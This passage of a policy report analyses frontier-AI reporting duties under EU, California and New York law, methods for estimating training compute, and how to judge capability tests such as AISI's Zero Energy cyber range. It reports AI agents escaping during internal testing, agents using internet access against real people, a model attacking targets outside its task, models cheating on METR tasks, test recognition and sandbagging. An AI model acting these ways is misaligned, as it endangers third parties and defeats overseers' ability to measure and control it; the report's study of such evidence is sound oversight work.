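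A formal case would also test how far the Act reaches, because the agents escaped during testing inside the companies and the Act exempts some research activities. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that lawyers were already disputing in October whether the Act covered the incidents. But the Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks from development as well as from sale, and Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission might treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. If a court rejected that reading, the Commission would find it harder to demand evidence about anything a developer does before release.

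### State laws in the United States

In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 53's predecessor, SB 1047, and appointed a working group to find another approach. SB 53 put the group's recommendations into law and was "much narrower" than SB 1047, according to California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). *Governing Frontier AI* (Tran, 2025) describes SB 53 as the first US state law aimed specifically at advanced AI systems. It took effect on 1 January 2026 (UC Davis, *Trump's Proposed National AI Framework Faces Uphill Battle*).

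The law targets "catastrophic risk", which The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* (2025) summarises as serious injury to more than 50 people or $1 billion in damage. Large developers must publish, follow and annually review a framework that explains how they assess and limit this risk. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a transparency report summarising their risk assessments and any role outside evaluators played. They may black out trade secrets and security-sensitive passages if they explain the nature of the cuts and keep the full version for five years. Separate duties cover serious incidents and the risks of internal use.

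A false statement in these public documents can break the law. But SB 53 does not require the company to publish the test records or its training compute. It also does not give any official the power to order access to a model, which the European Commission has.

Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, defends the design as one in which the state trusts companies to choose their own methods and disclose the evidence, and government bodies then verify the claims. The first part is already in place, but verification is less developed, and the report concedes that California needs a stronger system for evaluating models. It also leaves basic questions open, including which companies the law should cover and how detailed the frameworks should be. A year after the law passed, two companies could both comply with documents of very different depth.

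New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 with amendments that brought it closer to California's SB 53, according to Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* (2026). Both laws require published frameworks, transparency reports and incident reports, as Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* explains. The RAISE Act also makes large developers register with the state, which SB 53 does not. Registration began in November 2026 and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to WXXI News' *NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce* (2026). The register gives officials a list of the companies that should be reporting, so they can notice when one does not.

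| Law | Compute threshold | Revenue threshold for full duties | Status in early December 2026 | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | None | Enforceable, except for models on the market before August 2025 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | Over $500 million | In force | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 FLOP | Over $500 million | Registration has begun; other duties start on 1 January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

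The fines differ so much that they probably deter companies in different ways. A company with billions in revenue can easily afford a $1 million fine, so the state laws depend more on the embarrassment of a public violation.

Illinois has a similar measure, SB 315. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists it with bills in Michigan and Massachusetts as part of an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks, and the Carnegie report names Illinois as a state inspired by California. Neither description shows that developers must already send Illinois anything, so the worked assessment does not count SB 315 as a source of information.

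### The lapsed federal duty

The US federal government once had its own reporting requirement for AI developers. President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, imposed it under the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the president require information from industry. The requirement applied to companies developing models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA.

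These companies had to tell the government about their training plans, who held the model weights, and how they protected those weights. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do something dangerous. Anyone who owned a very large computing cluster had to report its location and total computing power. This last requirement was potentially valuable because the owner of a cluster is often not the developer, so officials could have compared the developer's account of a training run with the owner's account of the hardware.

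In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required companies to report every quarter under the order and answer the department's questions within 30 days. The rule never became final. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

No binding federal duty had replaced it by November 2026, when the Carnegie report described the federal government as still grappling with how to oversee frontier AI. Companies still decide what to tell the federal testing centre. The administration has also opposed state regulation. Trump argued in an order that 50 different sets of rules would burden start-ups. That concern is fair if every state creates its own forms, but California and New York have so far moved closer together. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, partly because of voters' concerns about AI, according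 to the Financial Times report that Uuk summarises. That may improve the prospects of a federal law, but a bill would give supervisors no information until it became law.

### The duties side by side

The table sets out the main standing duties, leaving aside those on incidents and internal use.

| Duty | Recipient | Timing | Must the developer supply underlying data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notification of a model with high-impact capabilities (EU) | Commission | Within two weeks of meeting the condition or knowing that the model will meet it | Only enough to show that the model meets the condition |
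| Safety and Security Framework (EU Code) | AI Office | Within four weeks of notification and two weeks before release | No |
| Model Report (EU Code) | AI Office | Before release | In part: results, methods and a few samples from each test |
| Technical documentation (EU) | AI Office | On request | In part: figures such as training compute, but not the logs behind them |
| Summary of training content (EU) | Public | When the model goes on the market | No |
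| Reply to a formal request (EU) | Commission | By the deadline in the request | Yes, if the request specifies it |
| Safety framework (California) | Public | Standing, with a yearly review | No |
| Transparency report (California) | Public | At or before release | No, summaries only |
| Registration (New York) | State office | From November 2026 | No |
| Framework and transparency reports (New York) | Public | From January 2027 | No |

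The Commission can get complete records only through the formal request, and it has to know what to ask for. In an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk also summarises, campaigners and researchers argue that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about compute and test results.

### When a duty produces nothing

Developers may fail to report even when they are required to. Training data is outside the worked list of fifteen items, but it is the clearest test of whether a reporting duty works, because the AI Act requires developers to report on it publicly. Since August 2025, every provider of a general-purpose model has had to publish a summary of its training content, using the Commission's template. Providers have until August 2027 to do this for models that were already on the market.

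*How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) grades the five summaries that a search had found in March 2026, seven months after the duty began. Four passed, including Hugging Face's summary for its SmolLM model and the Swiss AI project's for Apertus, which received top marks throughout. Microsoft's summary for its Phi model failed.

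The researchers found no summary from OpenAI, Google or xAI. Some companies had published a paragraph or two about training data in other documents, but these fell far short of the template. The grace period for older models doesn't explain OpenAI's missing summary, since the company released GPT-5 just after the duty began. Mozilla, which campaigns for openness in technology, supported the research, and another assessor might have graded the five summaries differently. But anyone can check whether a summary exists, so the main finding doesn't depend on the grading.

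Blankvoort and colleagues suspect that the companies took advantage of a delay in enforcement. The duty applied from August 2025, but the Commission could not penalize violations until August 2026. The cost of compliance is a poor explanation, because small teams with little money produced good summaries. Large developers do, however, have more to lose from disclosure, both to rivals and to copyright holders.

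Enforcement did not fix the problem at once. The 30 or more companies that received the second set of requests in August 2026 had not published detailed summaries and had stayed out of informal talks with the AI Office. The total number of companies without summaries may be higher, because this group would not have included any that joined the talks but published nothing. The Commission has not named the recipients, so the requests don't show whether OpenAI, Google or xAI had published by then.

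An assessor should therefore record in separate columns what the law requires and what the supervisor has received. If a required item is missing, the next step is to enforce the law. If no law requires the item, the supervisor has to rely on the developer's goodwill, find another source or ask the legislature to require it.

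## Estimating training compute and checking the figure

Outsiders rarely see the three compute figures on the worked list. These should be the easiest items to fill in, because they are numbers that developers have to plan for before training starts. Mulani and Whittlestone write in *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK* that AI companies used to publish the compute used to train their large models. OpenAI stopped doing so with GPT-4, citing competition and safety.

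### Why supervisors want the figure

A supervisor can learn how much compute a developer plans to use for a model before there is a model to test. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study by external experts for the European Commission, adds two more advantages. Outsiders can check the use of hardware without seeing how the developer trains its models, and a compute threshold mostly applies to companies with a lot of money, because compute is expensive. Compute also tracks general ability. The study cites data on 231 language models in which larger training runs tended to produce models that were better at predicting text.

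Training compute is much less closely linked to danger. Erben and colleagues warn that it does not reliably predict how well a model does on any single task, and a supervisor worried about cyberattacks cares about a few particular tasks. Late training steps that use little compute can also matter. Erben and colleagues calculate that one such step for Tülu 405B, an open model, took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, or roughly 1/80,000 of the compute used in the original training. The average gain on tests was small, but similar techniques can greatly improve specific abilities.

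Training methods also keep getting more efficient. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls between 3-fold and 60-fold a year. If a model took 10^26 FLOP to train, matching its ability a year later would take about 3 × 10^25 FLOP at the slow end and less than 2 × 10^24 at the fast end. Increasingly capable models therefore fall below a fixed threshold and escape attention.

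The Commission has called training compute an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities", according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, but considers it the best approach for now. Erben and colleagues would use it to select the 10 to 20 most advanced models for closer scrutiny, which is a sensible limit on its role. Supervisors have good reason to test a model with a high figure, but a low figure is a poor reason to skip the tests. Training compute also provides no information about a model's safeguards.

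### Counting from the model

One way to estimate training compute starts from the model's size and the amount of data:

Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the word fragments that developers split text into. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter that training takes for each token. The forward pass, in which the model makes a prediction, takes about two. The backward pass, in which the training software works out how to adjust each parameter, takes about four.

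The European Commission's (2025) guidelines for providers of general-purpose models give the example of a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens. Multiplying the number of parameters by the number of tokens, and then by 6, gives about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. This formula is also fairly accurate for much larger models. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, it gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, about 6% below the 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed calculation cited by Erben and colleagues.

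The formula suits "dense" models, which use all their parameters on every token. Many newer models use only some of their parameters on each token, and only those should be counted. If a model has 2 trillion parameters but uses 100 billion per token, an outsider who plugs in the advertised total will get an answer 20 times too high. The bigger obstacle is that developers of closed models usually treat both of the formula's inputs as trade secrets.

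### Counting from the chips

The other method starts from the hardware:

Training compute = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of a chip's theoretical peak speed that it achieves in practice. It is always below 100%, because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another.

Suppose a developer has 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second. It trains a model for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds, at 40% utilisation:

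100,000 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.40 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP

That estimate is well above the 10^26 threshold in California and New York. But an outsider may know only that the developer has the cluster, and the training run may have used just part of it. The table shows how the estimate changes with the assumptions.

| Assumption | Estimated compute | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|
| Whole cluster, 40% utilisation | 3.1 × 10^26 | Yes |
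| Whole cluster, 20% utilisation | 1.5 × 10^26 | Yes |
| Whole cluster, 60% utilisation | 4.6 × 10^26 | Yes |
| One fifth of the cluster, 40% utilisation | 6 × 10^25 | No |
| One fifth of the cluster, 40% utilisation, lower-precision arithmetic at twice the speed | 1.2 × 10^26 | Yes |

Erben and colleagues describe utilisation of 20% to 60% as typical for language models. Within that range, utilisation doesn't change whether the run crosses the legal threshold of 10^26, but the share of the cluster it used does. The run crosses the threshold only if it used about a third of the chips or more. The EU threshold is ten times lower, and about 3,300 chips would have been enough to cross it, so the unknown share hardly matters there.

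The number format, in the last row, is easy to overlook. Many chips run about twice as fast with shorter, less precise numbers, and the European Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision. A supervisor therefore has to ask which number format the developer used, as well as how many chips.

Measured utilisation can also differ a lot from what an outsider would assume. In *Thomson* (2026), a developer applied the Commission's method to its own models and estimated that training the larger one took about 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP. That is 2.2 times the figure that assuming a flat 30% utilisation would have given, mainly because one stage of training ran at 85%. The developer's estimate was still partly a guess, because it measured utilisation on its smaller model and applied the values to the larger one.

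The uncertainty had no legal effect in this case because, even at full peak speed, the chips could have performed only 7.1 × 10^23 operations, far below the 10^25 threshold. Supervisors can do the same check by multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed and the training time, leaving out utilisation. If the result is below the threshold, they can stop there.

EU rules let providers estimate training compute by any method if, in their best judgement, the result is accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. The European Commission expects them to document their assumptions. A developer could report 8 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith when the true figure was 1.04 × 10^25, just over the 10^25 threshold. Anyone reading a figure slightly below a threshold should therefore ask for the developer's assumptions.

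### What Epoch AI can estimate

Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute, keeps a public database of more than 3,200 machine-learning systems, with estimates of training compute where it can make them. If a developer publishes enough detail, Epoch can estimate the compute mostly with the two formulas; otherwise it has to assume some of the inputs.

Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* assumes utilisation of 15% to 35% for pre-training and 5% to 20% for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers. It repeats the calculation many times with values from those ranges to produce a spread of results. For models with too little published detail, it estimates a 90% confidence interval, a range meant to contain the true figure nine times out of ten.

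Such a range reflects the uncertainty better than a single number, but its limits depend on the assumptions. The developer in *Thomson* reported 56% utilisation in one stage of reinforcement learning, nearly three times the top of Epoch's range. A supervisor should record the whole interval, because an interval from 5 × 10^25 to 5 × 10^26 would leave open whether a model had passed 10^26, even though its midpoint is above that figure.

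In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Its summary gave no figure for GPT-6 Astra or any other closed frontier model of 2026, though estimates may exist for runs smaller than Grok 4's. Epoch finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, the largest runs would have reached about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP by mid-2026, five times the largest known figure. This projection extends a trend, so it cannot be used as an estimate for any particular model.

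Epoch has more evidence about data centres, which it tracks through satellite images and building permits. It estimates that Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site has about 1.1 gigawatts of power capacity and as much computing power as 700,000 H100 chips. A site that large is impossible to hide, but the estimate does not show which models the companies train there.

Estimates for whole companies are weaker and depend more on what the companies disclose. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* puts OpenAI's computing power at the equivalent of 103,000 H100s at the end of 2023 and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. The calculation starts from power figures that OpenAI disclosed, so it is only partly independent. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* states that its author has no great estimate of how much compute each of the five best-resourced developers uses.

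Estimating computing capacity from power also requires an up-to-date conversion ratio. By Epoch's figures for OpenAI, one H100's worth of computing took about 1.9 kilowatts in 2023 and 1.1 kilowatts in 2025. An analyst who applied the 2023 ratio to a new data centre would underestimate its computing capacity by about 40%.

### What one total leaves out

Even an exact figure includes only the activities that count under the rules. The European Commission asks for the "cumulative" compute that contributed to a model's capabilities, but allows several exclusions.

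| Use of compute | Counted in the EU total? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning and other post-training that changes the model | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data (training material that a model produces) | Yes, including material the developer threw away |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training a larger "parent" model whose abilities the developer passes on to a smaller one | No |
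| Training separate models that score answers during reinforcement learning | No |
| Failed experiments and exploratory research | No |
| Safety tests and other evaluations | No |
| Answering users after release | No |

The compute total includes reinforcement learning but doesn't show how much of the compute went to it. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that DeepSeek used about 20% of the compute for its R1 model on post-training to improve reasoning. Two models with the same total could have very different abilities if one developer used nearly all of it for pre-training and the other used a fifth to teach the model to reason.

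Excluding the parent model's compute leaves a larger gap. In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one. Suppose the large model took 10^26 FLOP and the small one took 8 × 10^24, including the compute used to generate its training material. The small model would fall below the EU threshold, although much of its ability came from a training run far above that threshold. The exclusion has a practical basis, because nobody has a reliable way to work out what share of the parent's compute should be attributed to the small model. A supervisor can still ask whether a parent model exists and how much compute it took.

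Experts also disagree about what to count. If a developer combines ten models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, into one, the Commission's approach counts all ten, for a total of 10^26. Erben and colleagues would by default count only the largest, or 10^25. They would also leave out synthetic data, partly because auditors may not be able to recognise it. A supervisor should check that two estimates use the same definition before treating a gap between them as suspicious.

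Training compute figures exclude the compute a model uses when answering. Reasoning models can reach better answers by working on a problem for longer, so a user with a large budget may get more out of a model than its training compute suggests. This use is growing quickly. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for overall computing capacity.

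### Comparing a developer's own figures

The easiest check is to require a developer to use both formulas and compare the results, as Erben and colleagues recommend. For example, Llama 3.1 405B's size and training data give 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and Meta used 16,384 H100 chips. At 40% utilisation, those chips would need about 68 days, which fits the two to four months that large training runs usually take. If Meta had claimed to finish in ten days, at least one of its figures would have to be wrong.

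Even when a developer reports honestly, the two methods can give estimates that differ by a factor of two, and Erben and colleagues call a gap implausible only if it is more than tenfold. In the worked example, a developer that reported 6 × 10^25 when the true figure was 1.2 × 10^26 would pass the comparison and stay below the American thresholds. A dishonest developer could also adjust all its inputs until the two estimates agreed.

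A supervisor can also work backwards from test scores and look into any model that performs unusually well for its reported compute. The developer may have hidden some of the compute, or it may have found a better way to train. Because efficiency can improve 3-fold to 60-fold in a year, an unusually high score justifies more questions but doesn't prove that the developer hid compute.

### Sources outside the developer

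Cloud providers have the most useful records. For billing, they track how many connected chips each customer had access to and for how long. In the worked example, their records could show whether the developer had 20,000 chips or 100,000. Epoch AI estimates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, so records from a few firms would cover much of it.

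Cloud providers' records give an upper limit on the compute used in a training run, since a customer may use the same chips for experiments or for serving users. A developer could also split its work among several providers, in which case one provider's records would cover only part of it. The records are less independent if the developer and the cloud provider are the same company, as at Google.

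"Know your customer" proposals would put this information to regular use. The name comes from banking, where firms must identify their clients to help prevent money laundering. Fist, Depp and Withers (2023), in *Response to OSTP "National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence Request for Information"*, urged the US government to track data centres that could train frontier models and to require checks on customers who use large amounts of compute. The lapsed US executive order on AI contained a basic version for foreign customers. Such a scheme could alert a supervisor to a company it had never heard of, but a customer's name does not reveal what the customer is training.

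The EU would struggle to impose this alone, because about 75% of data centres are outside Europe, and Erben and colleagues found it unclear whether the AI Act gives regulators any right to cloud providers' data. They suggest a voluntary version, in which developers ask their cloud provider for the records and submit them as proof. A developer with something to hide would not volunteer, but the supervisor would then know to examine it more closely.

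Chip sales show how much computing power exists and who bought it, but the buyer is often not the user. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) separates the two because some developers rent most of their capacity. Smuggled chips are also missing from the usual records. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of matching exports, a pattern consistent with large-scale smuggling. Comparing two countries' trade records can reveal hidden trade, but not where the chips ended up.

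Power supply and satellite images can show that a large site exists, roughly when it opened and how much computing it could do, but they are nearly useless for proving that a particular training run took place. If the whole New Carlisle site worked on one model at 40% utilisation, it would pass 10^25 FLOP in about ten hours and 10^26 in about four days. Satellite images taken before and after the run would show the same buildings. Developers may also learn to spread one training run over many small sites, which Barnett identifies as a way dangerous training could escape monitoring.

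### Cost and confidentiality

Developers already track compute closely because they spend so much on it, which weakens the objection that reporting is expensive. Reporting becomes more expensive if a supervisor asks for too much detail. In a cluster of 100,000 chips, some hardware fails about every 30 minutes, so a log for every chip would be messy. Erben and colleagues suggest accepting averages for the number of chips, utilisation and running time. The supervisor's costs can also be modest. Mulani and Whittlestone thought a policy manager and two experts could run a voluntary British pilot covering both compute and capability tests, though verifying the reports would take more people.

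Confidentiality is a more serious objection. Rivals can learn how a developer works from a model's size and the amount of training data. Hardware figures reveal less, which is one reason Erben and colleagues prefer them for regulation. But hardware figures don't easily separate one training technique from another, so the split between pre-training and post-training is harder to check as well as more sensitive. Mulani and Whittlestone propose that only a few trusted officials see unredacted reports, under rules agreed with the companies. Cloud providers also have a duty to their customers, so a supervisor could much more easily justify asking for only chip counts and dates than asking to inspect the work itself.

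### Grading the three compute items

The grades below are for a closed frontier model released in 2026, assuming the developer complies with the law and the AI Office asks for the technical documentation it is entitled to see.

| Item | European AI Office | California | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations used in training | Reported by the developer only | Not available | The EU requires a total, while California does not |
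| Hardware and site | Reported by the developer only | Not available | Satellite images may show the site, but only the developer's account links it to the model |
| Compute spent after initial training | Not available | Not available | The EU total includes it but does not list it separately |

The AI Office could move the third item up to "reported by the developer only" by formally requesting the split. Cloud records could raise the first two items. If the developer had its cloud provider send the records to the Office, they would count as a check through access the developer granted. If the law gave the Office a right to the records, they would count as independent evidence, unless the developer owns the data centre.

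## Judging the evidence on capabilities

Supervisors can use training compute to decide which models to test, but they need capability test results to find out how dangerous those models are. A test score depends partly on which version of the model the testers had, which safeguards were on, how much effort the testers put into elicitation, and what the test left out.

### The conditions behind a result

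The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published a well-documented example on 1 December 2026. It had built Zero Energy, a simulated company network, and told AI models to take control of the Windows systems in the company's research department, without instructions on how to do it. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026).

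AISI itself listed many of the test's limits. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* adds that AISI disabled internet access. RBC-Ukraine's *GPT-6 Astra прошла самый сложный кибертест британского правительства* reports OpenAI's explanation that AISI tested a pre-release version and that OpenAI applied stricter safeguards at launch.

| Condition | In the Zero Energy test | Likely effect on the result |
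|---|---|---|
| Version | Pre-release | Unclear, since the released version may differ |
| Safeguards | Off | Overstates what an ordinary customer could do |
| Starting position | Further inside the network than AISI intended | Made the attack easier |
| Defenders | Automated protection, but no person or AI responding to alarms | Made the attack easier |
| Windows security | One major protection off, and no updates from September 2026 or later | Made the attack easier |
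| Internet | Off | Probably made the attack harder |
| Tools and budget | A median of 73.1 million tokens and $168 per run for GPT-6.2 Astra | Better tools or more money might have raised performance |
| Human help | None | Understates what a skilled attacker could do with the model |

The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI as calling its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". This fairly describes the models' ability, since better tools or a human partner could only add to it. But the danger to a real company could be lower than the findings suggest, because the company may have staff watching for intruders. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the test did not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

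The starting position is especially important because a mistake in a router's settings let the models pose as machines inside the network, although they still had no login credentials. The test is therefore good evidence of what the models can do once they have a foothold, but weak evidence of whether they could get one. A supervisor who received only the success rate would not know about this limitation. AISI plans to test models both with and without a foothold in the next version.

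Restricting agents' internet access makes testing safer but can make a test less like a real attack. AISI had given agents internet access in earlier cyber tests because real attackers have it, but in a few runs the agents used it to act against real people. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) describes how AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and resumed most testing around 1 October, with tighter limits on internet access and live monitoring.

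### One model, several scores

A time limit alone can greatly change a score. GPT-6 Astra broke into Zero Energy in all 11 runs that went to completion, taking a median of 42.6 hours, so at least six of those runs took at least that long. If AISI had stopped every run at 40 hours, the model would have succeeded in at most five of the 11, or 45%, instead of 100%.

Speed is just as easy to misreport. The Jakarta Post wrote that GPT-6.2 Astra took just over five hours, which matches the fastest run in RBC-Ukraine's account. That run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, while the median run took 15.4 hours. Both figures are useful, but a supervisor who compared one model's fastest run with another's median would greatly exaggerate the difference in speed.

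The number of runs also limits what a test can show. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, but a model with a true success rate of 78% would do the same about 5% of the time (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05). The result is strong evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra usually succeeds under these conditions, though 12 runs are too few to distinguish a model that succeeds 90% of the time from one that never fails.

Scoring rules can make an even bigger difference. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR got 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated.

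Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks. It solves 40 as intended, fails 30, and passes the other 30 by exploiting a flaw in the test.

| Treatment of the 30 cheating attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 40 out of 100, or 40% |
| Leave them out | 40 out of 70, or 57% |
| Count them as successes | 70 out of 100, or 70% |

A time horizon is the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 50%. If the curve of success rate against task length is fairly flat there, a small change in the scores moves the horizon a long way. METR had also cautioned in May 2026 that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so the two higher figures are much less reliable than they look.

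The right way to score cheating depends on the decision the results will inform. An employer who wants to know whether the model can do honest work would count cheating as failure. A supervisor worried about cyberattacks might not, since much of an attacker's work is finding unintended ways into systems. The safest course is to ask for the results under each scoring method, along with the number of cheating attempts.

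The software around the model also affects the score. ARC-AGI-3 tests how well AI systems work out unfamiliar, game-like environments. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs it, published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on the same day. The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard test software and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view. The lower score is fairer for comparisons with other companies' models, because they can all use the standard software. The higher score is more relevant to judging danger if customers can use the same features.

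Testers call such surrounding software a scaffold. It can let a model use tools or divide a long task into steps. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, found that the benefit of the best scaffolds on a software engineering test peaked in late 2024, when they raised the average success rate by almost 40%. New models with only a basic scaffold did not match the previous generation's best combination of model and scaffold. The gap had narrowed by 2025, though AISI could not tell whether scaffolds had become less useful or the test had become too easy. A launch-day score can therefore become outdated if someone later writes a better scaffold, even if the model has not changed.

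### From a score to a danger

Even a carefully measured ability may be several steps away from harm. AISI asks models to write instructions for laboratory procedures, and an AI judge scores the instructions from 1 to 10. A score below 5 means the instructions lack at least one essential component. Researchers then tried some of the instructions in a real laboratory to check the scores. A developer that used an AI judge without this check would be reporting one model's unverified rating of another, so supervisors should ask who or what did the scoring.

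A more direct method is to measure how much the model helps people. AISI found that non-experts who used frontier models had 4.7 times higher odds (uncertainty range 2.8 to 7.9) of writing a feasible plan for recovering a virus than people who had only the internet.

The 4.7 figure compares odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so it does not mean "4.7 times as likely". If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, their odds would have been 0.25. Multiplying by 4.7 gives odds of about 1.18, or a 54% chance of success, which is 2.7 times as likely. That would still be a large effect, but people in the study only had to write a plan, and carrying one out also takes materials and practical skill.

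Safeguards need separate tests. AISI found that experts needed 40 times as much effort to get past one model's safeguards as to get past those of a model released six months earlier, at least for some kinds of malicious request. But it found vulnerabilities in every system it tested. Tests with safeguards on show what a casual user can get from a model, while tests with them off let testers estimate what someone could get by defeating the safeguards or stealing the weights. If a developer reports only the results with safeguards on, a dangerous model may look harmless.

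What a model can do is also different from what it tends to do. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports tests of whether the model would attack targets outside its assigned task. GPT-6 Astra did so more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. The testers had switched off the classifiers OpenAI uses to block such activity, and other AI models simulated the entire environment. The comparison between models is informative, but it does not show how often such attacks would happen in ordinary use.

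### When a model recognises a test

All these tests assume that a model acts the same way in a test as in ordinary use. The *International AI Safety Report* warned that models increasingly tell the two apart, so that assumption is becoming less reliable.

Suppose a model would take a dangerous action in 10% of real situations, but it recognises 80% of test cases as tests and behaves well in all of those. Testers would see the dangerous action in only 2% of cases, one fifth of the true rate. Running more tests of the same kind would make them more confident in the 2% figure without bringing it closer to the true rate. They could correct the figure if they knew how often the model recognised a test, but they usually don't know this.

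A high capability score is stronger evidence than a low one. If a model really breaks into a simulated network, it can do so whether or not it knew the network was simulated. A low score is more doubtful because the model may have deliberately performed below its ability, which researchers call sandbagging. AISI found that some models could sandbag when told to, but by late 2025 it had seen no evidence of models trying to do so on their own.

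Supervisors can ask how often the model mentioned being in a test, and whether its behaviour changed when testers made the setting more realistic. Reading the model's written reasoning only partly helps with the first question, because a model may react to signs of a test without writing about them. A clean result from an obviously artificial test is therefore weak evidence, even if the testers ran it thousands of times.

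### How AISI's access changed in 2026

Testers can control these conditions only if they have access to the model. AISI has studied more than 30 frontier systems since November 2023, often before release. Its early access depends on consent, which began to look less secure in September 2026.

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1, a model with relaxed safeguards for approved partners, on 1 September. AISI did not get to test it before its release. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, this was the first time AISI had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. ITPro also cited a Financial Times report that Anthropic had given similar American organisations access, and that British officials feared a wider protectionist shift.

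Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quotes Anthropic as saying that the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations". This confirms that the company left out organizations outside the U.S. but doesn't explain why. In his September letter to a parliamentary committee, AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, stressed that AISI still had early access to some of the most capable models and had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release.

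On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked for new models to be withheld from AISI until after a US review, and traced the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) quotes a senior US official defending this as "our policy with every new frontier model". If that was the policy, either US agencies had finished reviewing GPT-6 Astra before AISI tested it, or GPT-6 Astra was an exception.

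A British official confirmed to Bloomberg that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold models from AISI, in a report Business Standard published as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. OpenAI declined to comment, and Anthropic did not immediately reply. The British government said only that AISI continued to work closely with both companies and with the US government. So there is good evidence that the White House made the request, but less evidence of which models AISI missed because of it. Mint linked the request to Mythos 5.1, but that model came out more than three weeks before the first reports of the request, and Anthropic has not publicly given it as the reason.

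The dispute seems to have eased within weeks. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision and would let American developers share models with AISI before release. Trump's representatives and the two companies did not immediately respond to Reuters, according to its report in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The Indian Express noted that the AI minister's announcement that month did not specify every model AISI was testing. The announcement therefore did not show whether AISI had the Anthropic models it had reportedly missed out on.

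The Zero Energy results are stronger evidence of restored access, at least to OpenAI's models, because AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra. AISI says it will run the same test on other companies' models.

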